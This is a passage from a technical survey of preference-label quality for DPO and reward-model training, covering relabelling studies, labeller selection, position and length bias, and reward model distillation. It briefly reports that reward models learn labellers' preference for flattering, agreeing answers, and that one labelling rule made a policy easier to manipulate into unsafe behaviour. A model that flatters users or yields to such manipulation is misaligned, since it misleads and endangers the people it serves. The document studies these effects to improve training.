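The mistakes also have to be independent. If each labeller has a 60% chance of preferring a flattering answer to an accurate one, the rule that best fits the labels is to prefer flattery. Hard labels from a reward model that learns this rule raise the error rate on these comparisons from 60% to 100%. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed real human preference data using 24 features of answers and found that labellers favoured agreement with the user, among other features.

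Movva, Milli and colleagues found in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026) that a small number of interpretable features account for most of the preferences in seven datasets. This helps a reward model recover the main patterns from noisy labels, but if one of those patterns is a bias, the model learns it just as easily.

Averaging also overrides minority preferences. If 30% of users want a blunt one-line answer and the rest want an explanation, the minority's labels look exactly like a 30% error rate. The reward model will replace them with the majority's preference unless something in the prompt identifies these users.

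### Correcting AI labels with a few human ones

*RLTHF* tests a compromise between AI and human labels. GPT-4o first labels every pair, following a written description of the task and of what makes a good answer. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B then trains on those labels. The method ranks the pairs by reward margin, from those where GPT-4o's chosen answer scores far above the other to those where it scores far below.

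The pairs at the top of the ranking keep their labels. At the very bottom, the reward model contradicts the label so strongly that the method reverses it without human review. Humans label the pairs just above these, where GPT-4o is often wrong but the reward model's preference is less clear. A new reward model then trains on the human-labelled pairs, each repeated four times to give it more weight, and on the AI-labelled pairs from the safer part of the ranking. The cycle runs for several rounds on a random quarter of the dataset, and the last reward model relabels the whole dataset.

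By that point the method had used human labels for roughly 9,700 pairs in HH-RLHF (6%) and 6,500 in TL;DR (7%). On separate test pairs from HH-RLHF, agreement with the reference labels had risen from 74.7% for GPT-4o to 89.6%. On TL;DR, it had risen from 78.8% to 88.0%.

The human labels were essential. Agreement on HH-RLHF reached 87.7% with them, but in a version that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini and used no human labels, it rose only from 75.0% to 75.7% over five rounds. The AI labeller's mistakes were evidently consistent enough for the reward model to learn them as rules, so repeatedly training it on its own cleaned-up labels could not remove them.

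The final test used DPO to tune a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, changing only the labels and keeping the prompts and answers fixed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each tuned policy with the starting model on about 4,000 test prompts. The judging instructions asked for answers as concise as possible, so labels that made a policy wordier would have reduced its wins.

| Source of the labels | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
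|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| People, original labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, plus 6–7% human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| People, after a reward model's reversals | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| Reward model with 6–7% targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |

*RLTHF* calls the fourth row "Human", which is misleading. The row uses the reversed labels described earlier, which all match the preferences of a reward model trained on the original ones, so it shows what happens when such a model relabels the whole dataset. The main comparison on HH-RLHF, 49.2% for AI labels against 55.7% for "Human" labels, is therefore between two machine labellers.

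The original human labels did only slightly better than GPT-4o's, by 1.8 points on HH-RLHF and 0.2 on TL;DR. The sampling error on each win rate is about 1.5 points either way. The small gap fits the agreement figures, because the original human labels match the reversed ones in 75% and 80% of pairs, about as often as GPT-4o's do (74.7% and 78.8%). On HH-RLHF, passing the human labels through a reward model produced the larger gain.

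The low annotation cost calls for the same caution. The 6% to 7% of "human" labels came from the reversed set, so they relied on a reward model that had used all 161,000 human labels in HH-RLHF. A team starting with an unlabelled dataset would get fresh, uncorrected labels. The researchers argue that annotators with far fewer pairs to judge would make fewer mistakes. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The reversed labels are also unusually easy to match, because one reward model's preferences have regularities that another can learn. On the original HH-RLHF labels, a DPO policy that Yeh and colleagues trained predicted only 72% of the test set correctly.

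Which pairs people label seems to matter. Per human label, the targeted method improved the HH-RLHF reward model's accuracy 15.9 times as much as random selection did, and the TL;DR model's 5.3 times as much. The win rates exaggerate the benefit, though, because only the targeted labels passed through a final reward model before DPO.

### An early comparison of GPT-4 Turbo and human labels

Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024) had asked the question more directly in *The Paradox of Preference*. They compared two sets of labels for the same pairs of answers from 5,240 Chatbot Arena conversations. One set came from the people who had the conversations and the other from GPT-4 Turbo, a prompted language model rather than a reward model. They trained Zephyr-7B separately on each set and tested the resulting models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10.

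The starting model scored 6.753. DPO with GPT-4 Turbo's labels raised the score to 6.994, and DPO with human labels lowered it slightly, to 6.722. The researchers suspected that GPT-4, the judge, was favouring the model trained on GPT-4 Turbo's labels because the two GPT-4 models are closely related. They therefore showed 160 pairs of outputs to three in-house annotators without revealing which model had written which. The annotators preferred the GPT-4 Turbo version 63 times and the human-labelled version 46 times, with 51 ties. This result weakens the suspicion of bias but doesn't rule it out, since two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in eight.

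Other results from the same experiment make it hard to attribute the gap of 0.27 between the two labellers to their labels. With Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO designed to resist overfitting, the human labels produced the higher score, 5.484 against 5.125. When the researchers tuned β for DPO on the human labels, that policy's score rose to 7.184, above the GPT-4 Turbo policy, for which they had not tuned β. They also reversed 75% of GPT-4 Turbo's labels at random, and the score barely changed, from 6.994 to 6.984. If reversing three quarters of the labels makes almost no difference, a gap of 0.27 is weak evidence that one labeller is better. The reversal probably had so little effect because the dataset was small. On UltraFeedback's 61,000 pairs, the same reversal lowered the score from 7.225 to 5.928.

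### Values that new labels can erase

Human labels record more than average quality. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) uses GPT-4o to infer which preferences about style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness led an annotator to each choice, and adds them to the data so that later training can preserve them. A reward model combines all of these into one number, using weights it learned from whoever labelled its training data. If a hospital's annotators prefer a cautious tone and the reward model learned from people who like a confident one, relabelling replaces the hospital's preference for caution with a preference for confidence.

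Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, provide the broadest test of what reversal does. They reversed suspect labels in four datasets and trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each version with DPO. The two answers in each pair stayed the same. A separate reward model then scored the policies' answers, and the scores are comparable only within a column:

| Labels | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
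|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Reversed by majority vote of six public reward models | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Reversed by reward models trained on the same dataset | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Reversed by GPT-4o | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |

The majority vote helped on HH-RLHF, and so did reversing only the labels that all six models contradicted, which raised the score to 6.84. No other reversal clearly raised the score on any dataset. The score fell most on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where the majority vote halved it. This may be because the dataset's criteria for a safe answer conflict with the public reward models' general preferences. The result may also be unstable, because dropping the pairs whose labels all six models contradicted lowered the score almost as much.

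Yeh and Li examined 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data, and the answers were generic or made up. Reversing the label can't fix these pairs, and some of the other flagged labels were already correct.

The HH-RLHF column conflicts with the *RLTHF* result, where a reward model trained on the same human labels improved them. Three differences in procedure could explain this. Yeh and Li reversed a fixed percentage of the labels, which can include some that the reward models supported. Before DPO, they also repeated the supervised training on the newly chosen answers, so a wrong reversal harmed both stages. The scores in the table come from a reward model, while the *RLTHF* win rates come from an LLM judge. It therefore remains uncertain whether a model can safely correct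 its own training labels, even for HH-RLHF, the dataset with the best-documented errors.

### Full, partial or no replacement

The case for replacing all human labels is strongest for a large set of everyday requests with one hurried label per pair. Mistakes in such data are frequent and mostly unrelated to each other, and a model that overrules them doesn't discard anyone's considered judgement. Replacement can still lose useful information. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) labelled HH-RLHF with a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. Four annotators compared 250 pairs of answers from the resulting policies and two baselines. With DPO, the probe's labels did better than random ones but worse than 50,000 original human labels. With IPO, they did better than both, so whether a noisier labeller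 is good enough can depend on the choice of loss.

Replacing only some labels suits a dataset that mixes clear mistakes with matters of taste. Yeh and colleagues reversed only the 7% of HH-RLHF labels that none of their eight reward models agreed with. They kept the pairs where people's tastes differ and removed the harmlessness pairs with low agreement, which often had two bad answers. GPT-4o rated the resulting DPO policy at least as good as one trained on the original labels on 77% of 100 test prompts. That figure includes ties, so it overstates the improvement.

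A team that can still collect labels has better options than reversal. Yeh and colleagues suggest asking annotators to recheck any label that every reward model disagrees with, and assigning extra annotators to pairs on which the models split. For each new pair, the pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) retrieves similar human-labelled pairs and includes them as examples in the prompt to a group of language models, which then vote. The resulting data was used to train reward models, not DPO policies, so the benefit for DPO is still an inference. A team can also use a small sample of human labels to correct the machine labels statistically.

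Human labels are worth keeping when they express a standard that a general reward model could not have learned, such as a company's own rules, a specialist's judgement or a safety policy. They are also worth keeping in small, carefully annotated sets like HelpSteer2, where every method Yeh and Li tried for reversing labels lowered the score. In doubtful cases, the people responsible for the standard can judge a random sample of the disputed pairs without seeing either label. A sample of 200 estimates q to within about seven percentage points. If the reward model is right in half of the sampled pairs or fewer, the original labels should stay.

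## Choosing the reward model or other labeller

A developer who has decided to replace labels can use a reward model, a prompted language model or a simple rule. Public leaderboards rank reward models by accuracy, which *RewardBench* (2024), the first benchmark of this kind, defines as the share of pairs in which a reward model scores the better answer higher. However, a more accurate labeller may not produce a better policy after DPO.

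*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the original RewardBench because it sets one right answer against three wrong ones for most prompts. Guessing scores 25% instead of 50%, and reward models score about 20 points lower than on the original. The overall score is an average of six areas, so a model can score well overall and still be weak in one. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B led the published table with 84.1%, but its scores ranged from 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers to 66.3% at checking precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

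Malik and colleagues compared reward models' benchmark scores with their results in two uses other than DPO. The first was best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several answers (here 16) and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the picks. This is encouraging for pool labelling, which selects its chosen answers in the same way. The second was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method, where greater accuracy soon stopped improving the policy. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies. Performance dropped sharply if the reward model and the policy came from different base models, even when the reward model had a top score.

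Accuracy also counts every error equally. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) questioned whether accuracy on a fixed set of pairs predicts how a policy will perform. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) calls accuracy too coarse because different errors affect training differently. That paper covers policy-gradient reinforcement learning, but the objection holds for DPO too, since systematic errors shift the policy more than random ones.

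### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, ran the most direct test of benchmarks for DPO. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored every answer. For each reward model, the highest-scoring answer became the chosen one. The rejected answer came from a randomly drawn rank, and the draw was the same for every reward model. This is pool labelling, so the nine training sets differ in their texts as well as their labels.

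Frick and colleagues then tuned the same Llama model on each set and put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, where visitors cast 12,190 votes. The table also gives each reward model's accuracy on pairs in which exactly one answer is verifiably correct.

| Reward model used as labeller | Accuracy on checkable answers | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
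| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 1189 |
| None (starting model) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 |

Each Arena score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Four policies clearly beat the starting model, and four scored slightly below it. The best policy led the starting model by 38 points, which means that people would prefer its answers about 55% of the time. Larger labellers didn't reliably produce better policies. The 340-billion-parameter labeller came last, and the smaller InternLM2 model beat the larger one. A shared base model didn't guarantee a gain either. Skywork's Llama-3.1 reward model belongs to the same family as the policy and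 brought no gain, while the unrelated InternLM2-7B came third. The lineage effect in PPO may therefore not carry over to DPO on a fixed set of answers.

Plain accuracy on 16,038 pairs that Arena users had judged best predicted the ranking. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 with the policies' results, rising to 0.80 when they scored each reward model by its accuracy on its weaker categories of prompt instead of its average accuracy. Other measures tested whether a reward model would rank 20 well-known chatbots in the same order as people do, and these had almost no correlation with the results. A labeller can rank chatbots correctly on average and still mislabel many of the individual pairs that DPO trains on.

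RewardBench scores had a negative correlation with the results. *Libra* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists figures for four of the nine reward models that show how this could happen. Skywork's 27B model had the highest RewardBench score of the four, 94.3%, but the lowest accuracy on the Arena pairs, 56.6%, compared with 66.6% for Athene-RM-70B. Frick and colleagues had picked popular models that did well on RewardBench, and the four scores all lie between 90.2% and 94.3%, so small differences decided the order. The negative correlation therefore doesn't mean that a bad RewardBench score is a good sign.

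Nine policies are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely. A measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers chose the best measure after comparing many. In the table, accuracy on checkable answers has a correlation of about 0.6 with the Arena scores, but removing one model, Athene-RM-70B, lowers it to about 0.3.

Arena accuracy had a further advantage as a predictor because Arena users supplied the benchmark pairs, most of the training prompts and the final votes. Some of the resulting close match between benchmark and test may have been in style. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the votes for style, Arena accuracy predicted them slightly less well, while accuracy on checkable answers predicted them as well as before.

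### From PairRM to ArmoRM

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, saw larger gains after switching from the reward model PairRM to the stronger ArmoRM partway through their project. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and used the reward model to pair the best with the worst. They trained policies with several losses, including IPO, R-DPO (DPO with a correction for length) and their own SimPO, which replaces DPO's implicit reward with the average log-probability per token. The starting model had a length-controlled win rate of 26.0% on AlpacaEval and wrote 1,920 characters per answer.

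| Loss | Win rate, PairRM | Win rate, ArmoRM | Characters, PairRM | Characters, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3% | 48.2% | 1,883 | 2,000 |
| R-DPO | 41.1% | 48.0% | 1,854 | 1,933 |
| IPO | 35.6% | 46.8% | 1,983 | 1,830 |
| SimPO | 44.7% | 53.7% | 1,825 | 1,777 |

The win rate rose by 7 to 11 points with all four losses. Answers became longer under DPO and R-DPO but shorter under IPO and SimPO, so the labeller alone did not determine length. Meng and colleagues had also changed SimPO's training settings, which may explain part of its result.

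This was pool labelling, so the improvement reflects both new labels and new pairs. Meng and colleagues do not say whether they kept the original five answers. The gain did not extend to mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the starting model scored 68.7%, the DPO policy trained on PairRM labels 49.8% and the one trained on ArmoRM labels 54.5%.

ArmoRM did less well in the Arena experiment, where the policy trained on its labels scored 11 points above the starting model, close to the margin of error. The two studies used different starting models and different judges, GPT-4 Turbo in one and people in the other. *WildReward* (2026) compared reward models on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the starting model in the Arena experiment, and found that pairing the best and worst of four answers sampled in advance brought almost no improvement. It recommends comparing reward models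 with online DPO, in which the policy being trained writes new answers and the reward model labels them. If a model has already had extensive preference tuning, a single round of DPO on stored answers may not separate good labellers from mediocre ones.

### When answers can be checked

Accuracy was a better predictor in mathematics. Zhou and colleagues built Libra Bench from 3,740 solutions to hard problems, half of them correct, and tested whether labellers could identify the correct ones. Random guessing scores 50%. They then used seven labellers for DPO. Two policies distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generated four solutions to each training problem, and each labeller marked them as correct or incorrect without a reference answer. Every training pair combined a solution marked correct with one marked incorrect. This is also pool labelling, but here the labeller also affects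 the amount of data, because a problem yields no pairs if all four solutions get the same mark.

Policies trained with more accurate labellers consistently scored higher on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The most accurate labeller, Libra-RM-32B-MATH, raised the Qwen-based policy's score from 55.5% to 57.7% on the 2024 problems and from 39.2% to 43.3% on the 2025 problems. The Llama-based policy's score rose from 30.7% to 35.4% on the 2025 problems. These gains are modest, because each edition has 30 problems and four percentage points is little more than one extra problem solved.

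A simple calculation shows why accuracy matters so directly here. Suppose half of the sampled solutions are correct, and a labeller is right about each solution with probability a. A pair then has the correct solution as the chosen one with probability a², and the wrong one with probability (1 − a)². In the remaining pairs, both solutions are correct or both are wrong. For four of the seven labellers, their accuracy on Libra Bench would imply:

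| Labeller | Accuracy | Right way round | Both correct or both wrong | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 55.1% | 30% | 49% | 20% |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 66.6% | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 73.7% | 54% | 39% | 7% |
| Libra-RM-32B-MATH | 81.7% | 67% | 30% | 3% |

The share of correct pairs minus the share of reversed ones is a² − (1 − a)², or 2a − 1. This is 10% for the Skywork model and 63% for the Libra model, so switching from Skywork to Libra gives about six times as much useful signal. In practice, the two error rates differ. Libra-RM-32B-MATH accepted 25% of the wrong solutions and rejected 11% of the right ones, so its "incorrect" labels are more reliable than its "correct" ones.

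Chat doesn't show such a clear relationship, for several reasons. In mathematics, the benchmark, the labels and the final test all use the same standard, which is whether the answer is correct. In chat, the people who judged the benchmark pairs may have wanted something different from those who judge the policy. Libra's labellers also ranged in accuracy from near chance to over 80%, which makes a trend easier to see. Finally, a labeller can't reach high accuracy on checkable pairs by rewarding length, as it might on pairs where people like longer answers. Frick and colleagues included a baseline that always prefers the longer answer, and it was right on only 46% of their checkable pairs and 31% of those on programming problems.

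Zhou and colleagues' set-up also made a strong correlation more likely. Libra Bench contains AIME problems from the same two years as the final test, and some of its solutions came from the Qwen-based policy itself, so it is closer to a test on one's own data than to a general leaderboard. The best labellers were language models that reason at length before giving a verdict, such as DeepSeek-R1, which scored 78.8%. Labellers without such reasoning scored at most 69.1%. If the training problems come with reference answers, a program that compares final answers costs less to run and is more reliable than any of these labellers.

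### GPT-4o against a one-line rule

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, compared two labellers on exactly the same pairs, so their experiment is true relabelling. Each pair had one answer from Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct and one from its 1.5-billion-parameter sibling. One labeller was the rule that the larger model's answer always wins, which requires no reading of the answers. The other was GPT-4o, which scored them, and it agreed with the rule on 80.5% of the pairs. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open instruction-tuned model, on each set of labels:

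| Benchmark | Starting model | Larger model wins | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.1 | 69.4 | 69.9 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 29.6 | 31.7 | 31.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 31.2 | 42.6 | 40.6 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 71.3 | 78.6 | 79.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 46.8 | 57.7 | 62.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 86.2 | 84.4 | 85.7 |
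| HumanEval+ (stricter version) | 79.8 | 81.7 | 80.8 |
| Average of all 11 benchmarks | 57.2 | 63.4 | 62.9 |

The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels scored slightly higher on these seven benchmarks combined, mainly because of TruthfulQA. Its overall average was half a point lower than that of the rule's policy, so it must have scored about nine points lower in total on the other four benchmarks (GSM8K, DROP, BIG-Bench Hard and AlpacaEval). Geng and colleagues describe the two policies as comparable on everything except AlpacaEval, so most of that gap probably comes from AlpacaEval, where the rule's policy had a length-controlled win rate of 36.1%.

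They attribute the lower score to length. On the AlpacaEval prompts, the policy trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote about 200 more characters per answer than the other policy. If GPT-4o's labels favoured longer answers, the policy could have learned to write more without any gain in the length-controlled win rate. Comparing the unadjusted win rates would test this. Whatever the reason for the lower score, the policies differed this much in length even though they learned from the same answers and their labels differed on only a fifth of the pairs.

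The rule works because the larger model is better on average, scoring 57.5 across the 11 benchmarks against 45.8 for the smaller one. Many of the rule's labels may be wrong, but DPO tolerates scattered errors. Applying the rule costs nothing, whereas Geng and colleagues estimate that annotating a comparable dataset, the one used for Tülu 3, with GPT-4o costs about $10,000. The rule is useless if both answers come from the same model, as they do when a policy generates its own training data.

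A rule can have biases too. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to manipulate into unsafe behaviour than the smaller Qwen 2.5 model, so on prompts that attempt this, the rule "the larger model wins" tends to prefer the less safe response. Training on the rule's labels lowered the policy's average score for resisting these attacks from 90.1 to 74.7, while training on the original Tülu 3 preference data lowered it to 79.1.

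### Scoring answers alone or together

A prompted language model can label a pair in two ways. It can grade each answer separately, like a reward model, or read both and name the better one. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, compared the two methods on 1,000 human-labelled pairs from each of three datasets: TL;DR and the two halves of HH-RLHF. The figures show agreement with the human labels for four of their ten language models:

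| Labeller | TL;DR, alone | TL;DR, together | Helpfulness, alone | Helpfulness, together | Harmlessness, alone | Harmlessness, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79.3% | 72.8% | 74.3% | 68.1% | 81.6% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4 | 76.1% | 72.9% | 73.8% | 73.7% | 79.1% | 55.6% |
| Qwen2 72B | 75.0% | 71.4% | 73.3% | 71.2% | 73.9% | 67.2% |
| Mistral 8x7B | 75.9% | 67.8% | 72.4% | 68.6% | 72.1% | 51.2% |

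Grading each response separately matched human judgments more often than judging both together in all 28 comparisons that produced usable results. The gap was small for some models and very large on harmlessness, where GPT-4 did little better than chance when it judged both responses together.

Much of the problem is position bias, which means favouring an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Average agreement was 63.0% when the human-preferred answer came first and 69.3% when it came second. In the worst case, Llama 3.1 70B on TL;DR, agreement was 27.5% and 93.8% respectively, so the model was mostly picking the second answer. He and colleagues suggest that a prompt with two answers is harder to process because it is longer. Grading one answer at a time removes position bias.

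The comparison is somewhat unfair to joint judging, because He and colleagues averaged the agreement rates for the two orders instead of combining the verdicts. A judge that picks the second answer regardless of content on half of the pairs, and agrees with people 80% of the time on the rest, would average 65% agreement. A developer who ran both orders and kept only the consistent verdicts would get labels for half of the pairs, at 80% agreement. Grading the answers separately on a coarse scale often gives both the same grade, which leaves the pair without a label. Reward models largely avoid ties because their scores are continuous.

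Joint judging can still match a good reward model. On the Arena pairs, GPT-4o agreed with people 67.7% of the time when it saw both answers, compared with 66.6% for Athene-RM-70B. But the wording of the prompt can greatly affect accuracy. Frick and colleagues tried judging prompts from two benchmarks on checkable answers, and Claude 3.5 was right 68% of the time with one prompt and 59% with the other. That gap is as large as the gap between their best reward model and an average one, so a prompted labeller should be tested with the exact prompt it will use.

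### A selection procedure

Developers can use leaderboards to draw up a shortlist, preferably from the category closest to their task. They should choose between the candidates using their own pairs, since accuracy predicted results best when the benchmark resembled the training data and the final test. To compare two labellers, people need to judge only the pairs the two label differently, because the labellers are equally accurate on the rest. If two candidates label 400 pairs and differ on 100, people judge those 100 without seeing either label. If they agree with one candidate on 60 pairs and the other on 40, the first is ahead by two standard errors, and its accuracy over the full 400 is five percentage points higher. Comparing the labellers on each type of prompt can also help, since a labeller's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the Arena results better than its average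 accuracy did.

The next check is for length bias. Following Shinoda and colleagues, it compares how often a candidate agrees with people when the better answer is longer and when it is shorter. This requires human judgements on a random sample that includes pairs where the candidates agree. With 200 pairs in each group, a gap as large as FsfairX's 17 points would be clear, but a five-point gap could be chance. For pool labelling, the developer should also let each candidate select its pairs and compare the average difference in length between chosen and rejected answers. A candidate that selects much longer chosen answers than the others, without agreeing with people more often, is probably rewarding length. For prompted judges, the developer should also swap the order of the answers and count how many verdicts change.

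The developer can then do a small training run with each of two or three finalists, using the same prompts, the same DPO settings and, for relabelling, the same pairs. The answers should be stored or freshly sampled, whichever the developer plans to use in the full-scale training. Frick and colleagues used 8,000 prompts per labeller. Training one more policy on random labels shows whether the run can detect differences in label quality. This check is useful because in Devanathan and colleagues' small experiment, reversing three quarters of GPT-4 Turbo's labels barely changed the score. People or a judge unrelated to the finalists should evaluate the policies, and it takes about 400 comparisons to tell a 55% win rate from an even split. If the policies are equally good, the labeller whose policy writes shorter answers is the safer choice.

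## Turning scores into training pairs

After a reward model scores both answers in a pair, the developer must decide how DPO should use the scores. A hard label records only which answer scored higher, so it treats margins of 0.2 and 3 identically, although the Bradley-Terry formula gives the higher-scoring answer a 55% chance of being preferred at a margin of 0.2 and a 95% chance at 3. The alternatives use the size of the margin, either to select training pairs or to change the loss.

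### Six losses for the same pair

Let Δ be the reward margin, and let m be the policy's implicit reward for the higher-scoring answer minus its implicit reward for the other one. The table gives each loss at the start of training, when m is zero, and its pull, which is how fast the loss falls as m rises from zero.

| Choice | Loss | Loss at Δ = 0.2 | Loss at Δ = 3 | Pull at Δ = 0.2 | Pull at Δ = 3 |
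|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | −log σ(m) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Drop pairs with Δ below 1 | −log σ(m), or nothing | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Weighted hard label | −w log σ(m), with w = 2σ(Δ) − 1 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Soft label | −σ(Δ) log σ(m) − (1 − σ(Δ)) log σ(−m) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Target margin | −log σ(m − Δ) | 0.80 | 3.05 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Squared error | (Δ − m)² | 0.04 | 9.00 | 0.40 | 6.00 |

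The hard label reverses the existing mark if it contradicts the score. The threshold of 1 and the formula for w are only examples. With this w, the weighted loss takes the same first step as the soft label. After that, the weighted loss keeps widening the gap between the answers, more slowly for close pairs, while the soft label stops changing the gap when m equals Δ.

*Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu et al., 2025) shows that the soft-label loss equals the average loss training would use if many people labelled each pair. If people were evenly split on a pair, estimating that split to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence would take 97 votes. A reward model estimates the split from its scores for the two responses.

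Unlike a soft label, a target margin doesn't restrain training on close pairs, although both use Δ. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives the general form, in which the loss subtracts a target from the implicit margin. SimPO uses the same target for every pair. Setting the target to Δ instead trains the policy harder on clear wins, but close pairs still get a slightly stronger push than under a hard label, and the loss has no finite optimum. Wang and colleagues combined soft labels with target margins when training reward models and found the combination particularly effective on pairs with strong preferences.

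The weight can come from the policy instead of the reward model. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses tanh(m/2) to measure how much the policy agrees with a label, and reverses the sign if the label favours the other answer. This is the same function as w above, with m in place of Δ. A value near −1 means the policy strongly favours the answer that the label rejects.

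Soft labels, target margins and squared error all depend on the scale of the scores. At a β of 0.1, reaching a margin m of 0.2 multiplies the odds between the two answers by about 7, while a margin of 3 multiplies them by about ten trillion. Scores can also be overconfident. If people agree with the reward model on only 80% of the pairs where its margin is 3, the soft label for those pairs should be 80%, but the uncorrected margin gives 95%. Dividing all the margins by about 2.2 would correct this, and a developer can estimate the divisor from a small human-labelled sample.

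### Reward model distillation

The squared-error loss comes from the proposal by Fisch and colleagues to train on margins, which they call reward model distillation. For a prompt x with answers y₁ and y₂, the loss is:

Loss = E ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β log[ π_θ(y₁ | x) π_ref(y₂ | x) / ( π_θ(y₂ | x) π_ref(y₁ | x) ) ] )²

The last term is the policy's implicit margin. Swapping the two answers changes the sign of everything inside the brackets but leaves the square unchanged, so the pairs don't need to be labelled with which answer is preferred. A developer can score any collection of answers in advance and then train almost exactly as with DPO. The reward model can be much larger than the policy because it only runs during scoring.

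Fisch and colleagues prove that the policy that minimizes the distillation loss is also the ideal policy for reinforcement learning with the same reward and the same β. That ideal policy is the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β). Its implicit margins equal the reward margins, so its loss is zero. Any policy with zero loss must give every pair of answers the same probability ratio as the ideal policy does, and since probabilities add up to one, the two policies must be the same. The proof doesn't assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

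The equivalence assumes that the data cover every prompt and every possible pair of answers, and that the policy can represent any distribution. With two stored answers per prompt, distillation fixes only the ratio between their probabilities. The probabilities of other answers depend on how the policy generalises, as in DPO. The equivalence also does not protect against a bad reward model, because distillation reproduces any length bonus in r.

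Fisch and colleagues therefore add a pessimistic version with several reward models. It looks for the policy whose worst result under any of them is best, where the result is the average reward gained over the reference model, minus β times the divergence from it. In practice, the loss is:

Loss = minᵢ Loss_distill(rᵢ) + γ · KL( π_ref ‖ π_θ )

For each small batch of pairs, training uses whichever reward model the policy already fits best, and the second term keeps the policy close to the reference model. If the set of reward models is too small, it may not contain a good one. If it is too varied, almost any change will score poorly under at least one model, and the policy will hardly move.

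The theorem behind this version requires the set of reward models to include every weighted average of its members, because the proof swaps the order of a maximum and a minimum. A short list of reward models doesn't meet this condition. Suppose the set holds only two models, which rank a pair of answers in opposite orders with equal score gaps. The most cautious policy is then the reference model, but distilling either reward model produces a different policy. The practical loss is therefore better understood as a useful heuristic than as an exact solution.

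### Distillation on data skewed by length

Fisch and colleagues tested distillation on the length-skewed TL;DR sets described earlier. For plain distillation, they trained a new reward model on each skewed set and used its margins. For the pessimistic version, they trained five reward models on subsets in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the time. The reward model that had labelled all the pairs (the "oracle") scored the resulting policies.

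When the longer summary was preferred in half of the pairs or fewer, every form of distillation beat DPO and IPO, and the five-model version was generally the best. When the longer summary was preferred in more than 60% of pairs, distilling a single reward model worked best of all the methods. Adding only the divergence penalty to ordinary DPO gave no advantage over distillation, so the margins themselves seem to matter.

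The five-model ensemble apparently worked because its members had different biases. When the training data favoured short summaries, the policy mostly matched the reward models that had learned to favour long ones, and the reverse happened when the data favoured long summaries. An ensemble of checkpoints from one reward model did not improve results, presumably because its members shared a bias.

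This is good evidence that distillation can handle a skewed selection of pairs, but it doesn't show that distillation corrects a biased labeller, because every label in the skewed sets agreed with the oracle. The oracle itself favoured long summaries, so an ensemble that restored a preference for them would also have improved scores on the sets that favoured short ones.

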